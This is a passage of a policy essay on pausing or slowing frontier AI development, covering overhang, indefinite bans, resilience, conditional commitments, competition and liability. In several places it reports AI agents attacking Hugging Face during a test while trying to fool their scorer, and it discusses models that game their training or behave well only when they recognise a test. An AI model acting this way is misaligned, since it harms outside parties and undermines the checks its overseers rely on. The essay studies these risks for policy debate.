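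In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these deadlines limits training. Auditors could make a later limit easier to enforce, but Anthropic's abandoned pledge is a reason not to rely on the commitments alone.

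### What was impossible and what nobody attempted

Very little in this record was strictly impossible. The clearest exceptions are RAND's highest security standard and complete resistance to misuse, which no company can currently achieve, but these are safeguards rather than restrictions. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not build adequate safeguards, so the difficulty of building them was a reason to keep the promise. The promise was hard to keep because of the prospect of pausing alone.

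Other measures failed only in that nobody adopted them. No major government has ordered a general halt to frontier training or capped it, and the leading companies have not paused together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September, but Siddiqui notes that rivals might be hard to persuade. OpenAI has since said it will argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Because q concerns only restrictions that someone attempts, these unadopted measures do not count against it.

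A critic can reply that if fear of losing a race keeps governments from trying restrictions, the same fear could break any agreement they did make. This is partly right, and a government that joined reluctantly would probably leave early. But governments can be reluctant for other reasons. Condon reports that in September Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A president who also doubts the danger has little reason to find out whether a limit would work. In June, when his administration believed it had found a threat to national security, it had two of the world's most capable models taken offline the same day.

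## Whether it is better to wait and respond later

Some critics accept that AI may become dangerous and that governments could restrict it, but think it would be a mistake to do so yet. They expect researchers to learn more from stronger models, or society to adapt as the technology spreads, and they fear that a pause would end badly or not end at all. Many of these arguments come from a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought*, his review of the debate, that they could not agree whether a pause would help or do harm. The organisers found nobody to defend the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed the letter.

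### Learning from stronger models

Engineers rarely get a complex machine right at the first attempt, so they build it, watch it fail and change it. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher who opposed a pause in AI development, argued that alignment research works the same way. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would confine researchers to models that Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

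Belrose cited the period before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They relied mostly on theory, and Belrose thought the results were poor or even harmful, because mistaken ideas became orthodox when no experiment could contradict them. MIRI, a centre of this work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Progress came with large models, when companies learned to turn text predictors into helpful assistants by training them on people's ratings. Belrose feared that a pause would bring back the earlier conditions.

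The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers had no capable models before 2020, whereas during a pause they could keep testing and retraining the best ones already built. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked in 2023 said they were still fully occupied with GPT-4.

Belrose was also optimistic because developers can read and change every number inside a model. If a model were secretly planning murder, Belrose argued, training would detect the plan and almost surely weaken it, since the plan wouldn't improve the model's score. But training can reward cheating that the scorer misses, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool their scorer.

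Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He compares studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He wants to slow down now that models are worth studying, so the claim that research needs capable models can support either waiting or slowing down, depending on when it is made.

A simple calculation shows when waiting stops being reasonable. Suppose that waiting for the next generation of models would make the research done during a pause more useful by a fraction g. Suppose also that there is a probability h that the next generation is already too dangerous, so that the pause comes too late and achieves nothing. Waiting is better only if

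(1 + g)(1 − h) > 1, which means g > h/(1 − h).

If h is 1 per cent, the next generation of models has to make research only about 1 per cent more useful to justify waiting. If h is 20 per cent, research has to become 25 per cent more useful, and if h is 50 per cent, twice as useful. In 2023 h was probably tiny and g large. By late 2026 h is harder to dismiss, and g has probably fallen, because existing models already cheat and deceive in ways that researchers have not finished studying. Nobody has measured either number, but a critic who still wants to wait should be able to give rough estimates of both. Otherwise the argument for waiting would always apply, since researchers could always learn something new from a stronger model.

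Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI became dangerous and be slightly shorter than the lead over less careful rivals. Researchers would get nearly two years with the most informative models if the lead were two years, but only about six months if it were seven months, which is Finke's estimate of the United States' lead over China. The pause's supporters admit that nobody knows exactly when the danger will begin or how long the lead is, so they recommend caution about both.

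In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends a similar delay in making laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked for transparency first and binding rules later. That plan was reasonable, but waiting for evidence works only if governments can act on it quickly. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had clearly arrived, and he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind AI's progress.

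### Overhang

Pausing AI training does not stop chip production. Suppose the computing power available to developers doubles every six months, as in Gan's example. After a one-year pause, they have four times as much as when they stopped. If the pause ends all at once, the next training run can be four times as large as the last. Without the pause, developers would have taken a year to reach that size, probably through several smaller increases.

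Belrose attributes almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to jumps of this kind. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones and have time to notice mistakes. After a jump, the new model may be much more capable than anything they have tested.

The size of the overhang depends on what keeps growing. Belrose used the rate at which chip performance per dollar grew between 2006 and 2021, doubling every two and a half years. Gan's faster rate is for a country that also keeps installing more chips. The last column of the table combines Gan's rate with a threefold yearly gain from better methods.

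| Length of pause | Chips improve, but spending stays the same | Computing power doubles every six months | The same, with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 4 times | 12 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 16 times | 144 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | about 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |

The larger figures assume that companies keep buying chips as fast as before, even though they cannot use the chips to train bigger models. Customer demand might justify many of those purchases, but probably not all.

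A large overhang produces a jump only if developers can use all of it at once. After a one-year pause, a regulator could let the largest permitted training run double every six months, the rate before the pause. There would be no jump, and developers would stay a year behind the old trend for as long as the limit applied. If the limit doubled every four months instead, developers would return to the old trend after two years. Even an abrupt end to the pause would only bring computing power back to the old trend, not above it, and the harm would come from skipping the stages in between.

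Releasing an overhang slowly takes political discipline, and Belrose doubts that governments would have it. If countries outside the pause were catching up, politicians would want to lift the pause quickly. In the worst case, a government plans to phase out the pause over years but abandons it within a few weeks because a rival has caught up.

Some of the overhang would be used up during the pause. A model gives better answers if it can draft several, compare them and check its own work, and cheaper computing lets it do more of this. Abilities would therefore keep improving while training was halted, which makes the pause less effective but also makes the jump smaller when training resumes.

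Pausing one part of AI development while the rest continues may do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland modelled Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by six weeks without stopping other research. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two or three days later, so the company would recover about 95 per cent of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. This is evidence only against narrow pauses.

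Limiting chips as well would change the result. Suppose computing power normally grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, for combined progress of twelvefold a year. If governments freeze the supply of chips and research continues, progress falls to threefold a year. Five years' worth of normal progress then takes about eleven years, and no unused chips pile up. Belrose objects that hardware is politically much harder to restrict than training, because games and scientific computing depend on the same kind of chips. Freezing only data-centre chips would avoid some of that opposition, but it would still limit how many people could use existing models, which adds to C.

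### A pause that nobody lifts

A growing overhang also makes people more reluctant to end a pause, because they can see that a jump would follow. This is one reason why Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a temporary halt would become indefinite. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. Barnett later helped write the Mechanize essay on inevitability, which is compatible with his earlier worry if a ban can last for decades but not for ever.

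Barnett described several ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, or extend a measure they had introduced as temporary. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Regulators could also allow AI development in theory but make the rules so strict that almost nobody built anything, as Barnett thinks happened to American nuclear power after 1990. Because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination, Barnett doubts that anyone could prove AI safe within decades if the law required such proof before a pause could end.

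Barnett's examples show that a pause can last much longer than planned, but not that it usually does. He also lists moratoria that soon ended, including the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments. That halt ended with rules that laboratories could follow, whereas the AI pause he discusses would end only with a proof that nobody knows how to give. Governments can reduce the risk of an overlong pause by making it expire unless legislators renew it, and by setting a standard that developers have a realistic chance of meeting.

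Barnett also thought that maintaining a ban for decades would require something close to a worldwide police state. Computing had halved in price every two or three years since 1945, so even if governments made it ten times as expensive, the price could return to its old level within a decade. He compared countries that would break the ban to tax havens, which survive because each gains by undercutting other countries. He thought the gains from AI would be much larger.

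Alexander called the fear of a world dictatorship silly. He expected people to stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops, so he thought a treaty was far more likely to fail than to enslave anyone. But he took more seriously a ban that wouldn't require a police state. California has made it extremely hard to build houses just by making the process slow and annoying. Barnett replied that housing restrictions can work in one state, whereas a ban on AI fails if people can train models in Switzerland.

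If Barnett is right about enforcement, ordinary governments are more likely to lose control of a long pause than to maintain it forever. The pause might then collapse and release its overhang. In the inequality, a collapse would add to F, the harm done by a failed attempt, while a ban that lasts too long would add to C.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on what people would lose by living without advanced AI. Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century, most likely from engineered diseases. A danger of exactly 50 per cent, spread evenly over the century, would be about 0.7 per cent a year. If catastrophe and severe decline both counted as a total loss, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.6 percentage points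 to be worthwhile, and a ten-year pause by nearly 6 points. A pause longer than about 32 years would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole 20 per cent.

This calculation overstates the harm of a short pause, because Alexander expects the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical. It still explains why someone can support a brief pause but fear a permanent one. Alexander was willing to consider a short, carefully timed pause, or a longer one if other countries joined.

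The harm from waiting also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom once calculated that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because so many people might live in the future. Barnett objected that this treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that civilisation would be just as valuable after the wait. He asked why it would be so hard to give AI the right values if human values could survive millions of years of change intact. Someone who gives extra weight to people alive today has more reason to hurry, as in Bostrom's later model.

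### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Other critics think society can respond as problems appear, because a new capability takes a long time to change anything. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They describe four steps:

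1. Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the method into products.
3. Adoption: a person or organisation decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through the economy as people change how they work.

Different things limit the speed of each step. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and work around production lines before they gained much from them. Even product development is slow where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero took only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn by crashing.

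Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most benefits and risks come from using AI, not from developing it, so faster invention does not by itself mean faster harm. They expect companies to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would soon switch it off and redesign it. In the inequality, Δp is small because people will catch most failures before they become catastrophic.

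Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the inequality itself. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has comparable data or a precise model for an AI catastrophe, so they regard estimates of its probability as little more than personal opinion. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

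This is a fair warning against false precision, but leaving AI unrestricted also affects people who reject the beliefs behind that choice. A government that declines to estimate the danger still has to decide what to do about it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put resilience first, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it came from a marketer or a thief, so refusing such requests would mostly hurt honest users. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people regardless of who wrote the message. To guard against biological weapons, companies that make DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials.

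By contrast, they consider keeping powerful AI in a few hands a brittle protection. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one, the protection disappears, and a society that depended on it has no other defence. Concentrating AI in a few companies also means many products share the same weaknesses.

The columnist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI is normal, and concluded that its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses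 the normal lawmaking process. They argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it has more of these features.

In that reply, they concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because a criminal can use a new model at once, whereas a hospital has to retrain its staff before it can benefit. Their case therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They think this is often true, since defenders can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. But they expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

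They also argue that restrictions on access work for only a few months, because open-weight models soon match the best closed ones. That is a good argument against relying on access controls, but it applies less well to pacing, which delays the development of the first such model. If followers learn partly from the leader, as in Gan's model, slowing the leader also delays the open-weight equivalent.

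Slowing AI development can give society time to build resilience. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said OpenAI might have to slow down to let society "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president alone can order a few companies to slow down. The slower a government is to build defences, the more it needs the extra time.

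### Harm before release

The four steps assume that a model has to leave the laboratory before it can do much damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. Most of them ran on a research model that no customer had yet adopted. The test was itself the kind of less important work in which the agents should have had to prove themselves before doing anything more important.

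Resilience still helps in such a case. Better security at Hugging Face would have made the attack harder whether it came from a criminal or from an AI agent. But the slow spread of technology through hospitals and factories would not have delayed the attack.

AI research has a similarly short path from invention to use. A laboratory that trains a better model can immediately use it to help develop the next one, without new customers, new buildings or a regulator's approval. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI research was more likely to be automated gradually than all at once. They did not rule out that self-improvement could accelerate invention without limit, but argued that conditions outside the laboratory would still slow its effects.

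By November 2026 their position had shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and advanced AI to transform society, though at a pace that people and institutions will set. They say they take AI self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they criticise campaigners who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

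Kapoor and colleagues doubt most forecasts of explosive progress because they rely on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

That result is evidence against full automation at the time of the tests, but it is much weaker evidence against rapid acceleration. An agent that cannot produce an acceptable paper alone can still write code and run experiments for people who can, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Even so, the tests could give useful warning if Kapoor and colleagues said in advance which result would change their policy.

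Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay divides measures for resilience into those that help however AI develops, such as protection for whistleblowers, and those that help only if AI is a normal technology, such as releasing open models. They concede that measures of the second kind, including open releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to be able to change course has to decide before release what would make it do so.

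### Deciding now and restricting later

A conditional commitment sets the trigger for a restriction in advance and applies the restriction only if the trigger is reached. Development can continue while the danger is uncertain, and people do not have to start arguing about how to respond once the danger becomes clear. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter stating that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

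The inequality shows when waiting is better than restricting at once. In the earlier example, the catastrophe costs 100, the restriction costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of holding, and a failed attempt costs a further 2. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is on a dangerous course, and that a working restriction cuts the risk by 20 percentage points if it is and by nothing if it isn't. A working restriction then cuts the risk by 4 points on average, and restricting now just breaks even.

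Suppose governments agree on a trigger that would go off in time in 70 per cent of dangerous cases and by mistake in 20 per cent of harmless ones. If the chance of a dangerous course is 20 per cent, they restrict AI only 30 per cent of the time and come out ahead by 0.8. If the chance is 50 per cent, restricting now yields 3 and waiting for the trigger only 2.6, because missed warnings do more harm on average. Conditional commitments therefore suit people who think the danger is possible but not especially likely better than they suit pessimists, unless the trigger is very reliable or waiting makes the restriction more likely to hold.

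The table compares some commitments that Anthropic has made or Amodei has proposed.

| Commitment | What triggers it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy, since dropped | Safeguards are not ready for the next level of capability | Anthropic | A pause |
| Amodei's statement in November 2026 | Anthropic stops believing that AI can be built safely | Anthropic | Anthropic stops |
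| Anthropic's experimental wait | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | 14 days without using it to improve later models |
| Proposed legal wait | A company trains a significantly more capable model | The law, with an agency able to extend the wait | 60 to 90 days without such use |
| Proposed power to block | A model poses an unacceptable risk to the public | The government, under a set procedure | No release, or no further training or internal use |

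The clearest triggers have the mildest consequences. Anyone inside Anthropic can tell when it has finished training a model, but the wait that follows is only 14 days. Häggström imagines that six more generations of models would lead to a critical level of capability, and six such waits would total 84 days. By contrast, Anthropic's promise to stop altogether depends on what its leaders believe, so outsiders could not show that the company had broken it.

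Lifland thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous models, though he expects disputes over its use because the science of assessing risk is so immature. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than wait for a model to fail a safety test. A cap requires less judgement, but it also restricts companies when nothing is wrong. He estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

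Like any limit on capability, a trigger has to be set some way below the dangerous level, and someone other than the company should check it. Regulators also need the legal power to act, inspectors who already know where the chips are, and a tested way to stop a training run. If they start putting these in place only when the trigger is reached, the commitment helps them little.

The limit also has to apply to competitors. According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed in 2026 that leading laboratories set up a way to slow or pause training together, and warned that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. A law could bind every company within one country, but a trigger shared with China would also need verification.

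Finally, the commitment should include conditions for ending the restriction, or the restriction risks becoming the indefinite ban Barnett describes. A waiting period avoids this problem because it ends on a known date unless an agency extends it. Lifland thinks even the 14-day version is useful because it gives a company practice at holding back a model it would like to use.

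## Whether competition makes AI safe without restrictions

If competition will keep AI safe, nobody needs to agree on a trigger for restricting it. People who expect this tend to conflate two arguments. The first is that companies will take care out of self-interest, because customers, courts, insurers and job applicants punish a company whose products do harm. The second is that if many AI systems exist and none is much stronger than the rest, the others will stop any that misbehaves. Both imply that Δp is small, but either could be right without the other, since careful companies might still produce one dominant AI, and dozens of AIs might restrain one another even if careless companies built them.

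### Leaving safety to the market

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that the law should allow new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to justify it. He says people learn to live with an invention by using it and making mistakes. In his view, a government that plans for every worst case also prevents the best outcomes, leaving its citizens with fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. When something goes wrong, Thierer usually prefers lawsuits, social pressure and voluntary standards to requiring everyone to get a regulator's permission.

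Thierer allows exceptions for harm that is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, where he writes that precaution might make sense. Losing control of AI would be irreversible and catastrophic, but many people who worry about it think it neither highly probable nor immediate, so on a strict reading it fails his test. Yet his examples of things that governments rightly restrict are uranium and bazookas, and most people who owned some uranium would not cause a catastrophe. He seems to accept that a modest probability is enough when the loss is large. If so, he has to weigh probability and loss together, as in the inequality. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let AI experiments proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". That condition is easier to meet after July 2026 than it was in 2016.

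The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, made a more combative case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wanted companies large and small to build AI as fast as they could, with open-source projects free to compete, and accused some supporters of regulation of wanting protection from competitors. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a podcast from the same month, discussed why the free market should decide AI's future. But Andreessen's main reason for thinking that AI will not kill everyone is that a machine is not alive and so has no goals of its own. If he is right, that danger does not exist, whether or not companies compete. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a problem for this view, since they needed no motive beyond getting a passing score.

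Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, made a purely commercial argument in September 2026. He wrote that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so laboratories have a strong incentive to align their models. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he cited Meta as an example, because it had delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same.

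This is a good reason to expect agents to obey their users, but a weaker reason to expect them to be safe for everyone else. An agent that breaks into a bank at a thief's request is obeying its user. Customers also can't reject an agent for faults they don't notice, and a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might behave just as well during a buyer's trial.

### Sacks's reply to the pacing proposal

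David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, used the commercial argument against Amodei's call for pacing. He replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they should go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks refused to give them in return either a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that would supersede product liability, the body of law under which companies pay for harm done by defective products. In an interview with Bloomberg, he called making a product safe a basic obligation and said the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He would accept some standards for transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent.

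Sacks is right that no law obliges a company to keep going. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, making the same point about the AI employees who signed the July letter on pacing: "They could just stop." OpenAI did stop some of its training twice in 2026. But a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, and it prevents only its own accidents. The letter's signatories conceded that no company would slow down on its own.

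Sacks advised the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence. An agreement would spread the burden of restraint among them, but antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold products back. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that the ban helped prevent unsafe construction, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was against the public interest. AI companies could probably still agree on narrow safety standards, but a joint limit on the speed of progress would carry a real legal risk.

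Sacks reasonably worries that companies allowed to discuss slowing down may also discuss protecting their profits. A government could reduce that danger by limiting a waiver to listed safety measures and sending officials to the meetings. He also objects to an approval process, which he called "a DMV for AI" in August, after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for tests and a handicap against China, according to Fortune (2026). The queues would add to C, the cost of restricting, but this objection does not show that companies would be careful without an approval process.

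### The race to the top

Amodei also relies on competition, though he does not think it is enough. He has long described Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads others to copy it. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of such a practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

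This is Amodei's account of his own company's hiring, and he gives no figures, but other companies have copied Anthropic several times. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman soon said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Anthropic's reputation for caution has not ruined its business either. Karpf, who is no admirer of the company, describes it as beating OpenAI at its own game, with two profitable quarters in a row. It is harder to tell whether customers chose Anthropic for its safety or for the quality of its models.

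Other evidence suggests that customers and investors do little to punish AI companies for safety failures. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was short of capacity for new subscribers, so the attack had evidently not ended demand for its products. The Capitol Forum's opinion article *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* recalls that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence. The team got between 1 and 2 per cent, according to *The New Yorker*, and OpenAI later dissolved it. OpenAI had made the promise while raising money, so investors had some reason to care whether it was true. According to the Center for Humane Technology, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, has written that competitive pressure pushes companies to sacrifice safety.

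These cases fit the rule that competition spreads a practice when companies gain more from it, in recruits, customers and goodwill, than they lose, however much it helps or harms outsiders. Publishing a framework or giving evaluators desks costs a tiny part of a training budget. But a pause can make a company lose its lead, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competitors would not make the same one.

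Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's presence makes its rivals both safer and faster, nobody can tell from safety practices alone whether it has lowered the overall risk.

Karpf doubts that copied practices will mean much unless the law requires them. Supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a company may hope for a job there, where entry-level salaries are around $400,000. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. METR's work at Anthropic was unpaid, which partly addresses this complaint, but it still depended on the company's cooperation.

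### Accidents too large to pay for

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Any benefit from testing agents on hacking exercises went to OpenAI and its customers, while Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, suffered the attack. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, Josh Marshall describes the past quarter-century of Big Tech as a story of externalities that nobody properly accounted for. Liability is the usual market remedy. A company that has to compensate everyone it harms will spend money to prevent those harms.

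The remedy fails when the company cannot pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The company cannot lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion.

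Suppose a safeguard costing $3 billion would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It would save society $9 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. The table shows how much it would save the company.

| The company's position | What the safeguard saves it | Worth $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| It could pay for all the damage | $9 billion | Yes |
| It can lose only its own $100 billion | $0.9 billion | No |
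| It has full insurance, and the insurer charges less for a safer company | $9 billion | Yes |
| It has full insurance, and the insurer cannot tell whether it has the safeguard | Nothing | No |

As Shavell showed, a rule that makes companies pay only when they have been careless can work slightly better. A company that takes the care the law demands escapes the entire $1 billion, not just nine-tenths of it, but it still would not spend $3 billion to do so.

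Larger companies have more to lose. Alphabet is worth well over $1 trillion and could in principle pay for this accident. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed a large part of humanity, and afterwards there might be no court to sue in. The incentive to avoid accidents is also weakest for a company that expects to go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds, because the threat of bankruptcy after an accident will hardly deter it.

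### Making liability and insurance work

Sacks's argument also assumes that courts already hold AI companies to account. FAI's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) notes that software has mostly escaped liability for the harm it causes, and that many American innovations flourished under legal waivers, including rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media. Even Thierer, who prefers lawsuits to regulators, wants to protect online intermediaries from "punishing liability".

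The EU will go further from 9 December 2026, when its law will treat software sold by itself as a product and make its maker pay for harm caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. But only individuals can claim, and only for products that a company has put on the market or into service. Hugging Face could not have claimed, since it is a company and most of the agents that attacked it ran on an unreleased model.

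Some defenders of free markets distrust lawsuits too. The R Street Institute points out that the cost of the American tort system, through which people sue for compensation for harm, grew by 7 per cent a year between 2016 and 2022, nearly twice as fast as the economy. It argues that competitive markets with informed customers reward responsible companies better than lawsuits do. But informed customers do little to protect people who never bought the product, so anyone who rejects both lawsuits and regulators needs another way to protect those people.

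Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that liability may be the best tool available, since courts can adapt it to AI without waiting for new legislation. They could, for instance, treat training very capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, for which people must pay for the harm they cause even when they have taken care. To get around the judgment-proof problem, Weil has also proposed that when an AI causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the risk the company took.

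Suppose the practice that creates the 1 per cent risk of a trillion-dollar accident also has a 10 per cent chance of causing one that does $100 million of damage. To make the company bear the $9 billion of expected loss it would otherwise not pay, a court would have to award punitive damages of $90 billion after the small accident, since there is only a one-in-ten chance of that accident happening. That award would be 900 times the actual damage. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above about nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so Weil's proposal would probably need a new law after all. Even far smaller awards would still make companies more careful than they are now.

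Under compulsory insurance, companies pay before anything goes wrong. In the example, an insurer that expected to pay $10 billion would charge at least that much, but would lower the premium by $9 billion if the company installed the safeguard. But if the insurer cannot see what the company is doing, insurance removes the incentive to install it, as the last row of the table shows. Shavell later reached the same conclusion about compulsory insurance in general.

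CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and strained five more. The most basic problem is that insurers do not currently know which models their customers run, how they supervise them or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' safeguards. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. Some large insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, but specialists and start-ups, including the one Trout works for, are starting to cover it.

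These markets mostly serve businesses that use AI. Cover for a developer's trillion-dollar accident would be much harder to arrange, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital in 2024. The nuclear industry faced a similar difficulty. American law makes reactor operators buy insurance and pay into a shared pool after an accident, and caps their liability at the combined total of about $16 billion. It also requires them to have a licence, so the insurance supplements regulation.

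ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes two alternatives to ordinary liability. Lawmakers could give companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, or they could set up a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. Immunity might reveal problems sooner, but it removes the threat of damages, so safety would depend entirely on the audits. A fund helps victims quickly but deters nobody unless the riskiest companies pay the most into it.

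Better liability rules would still help with fraud, faulty advice and ordinary hacking, which are much more common than catastrophes, and Sacks, Karpf and Amodei all want companies held responsible for the harm they cause. But compulsory insurance against the largest accidents may not be an alternative to restriction, because a company has to stop if no insurer will sell it the cover the law requires.

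### AI systems that check one another

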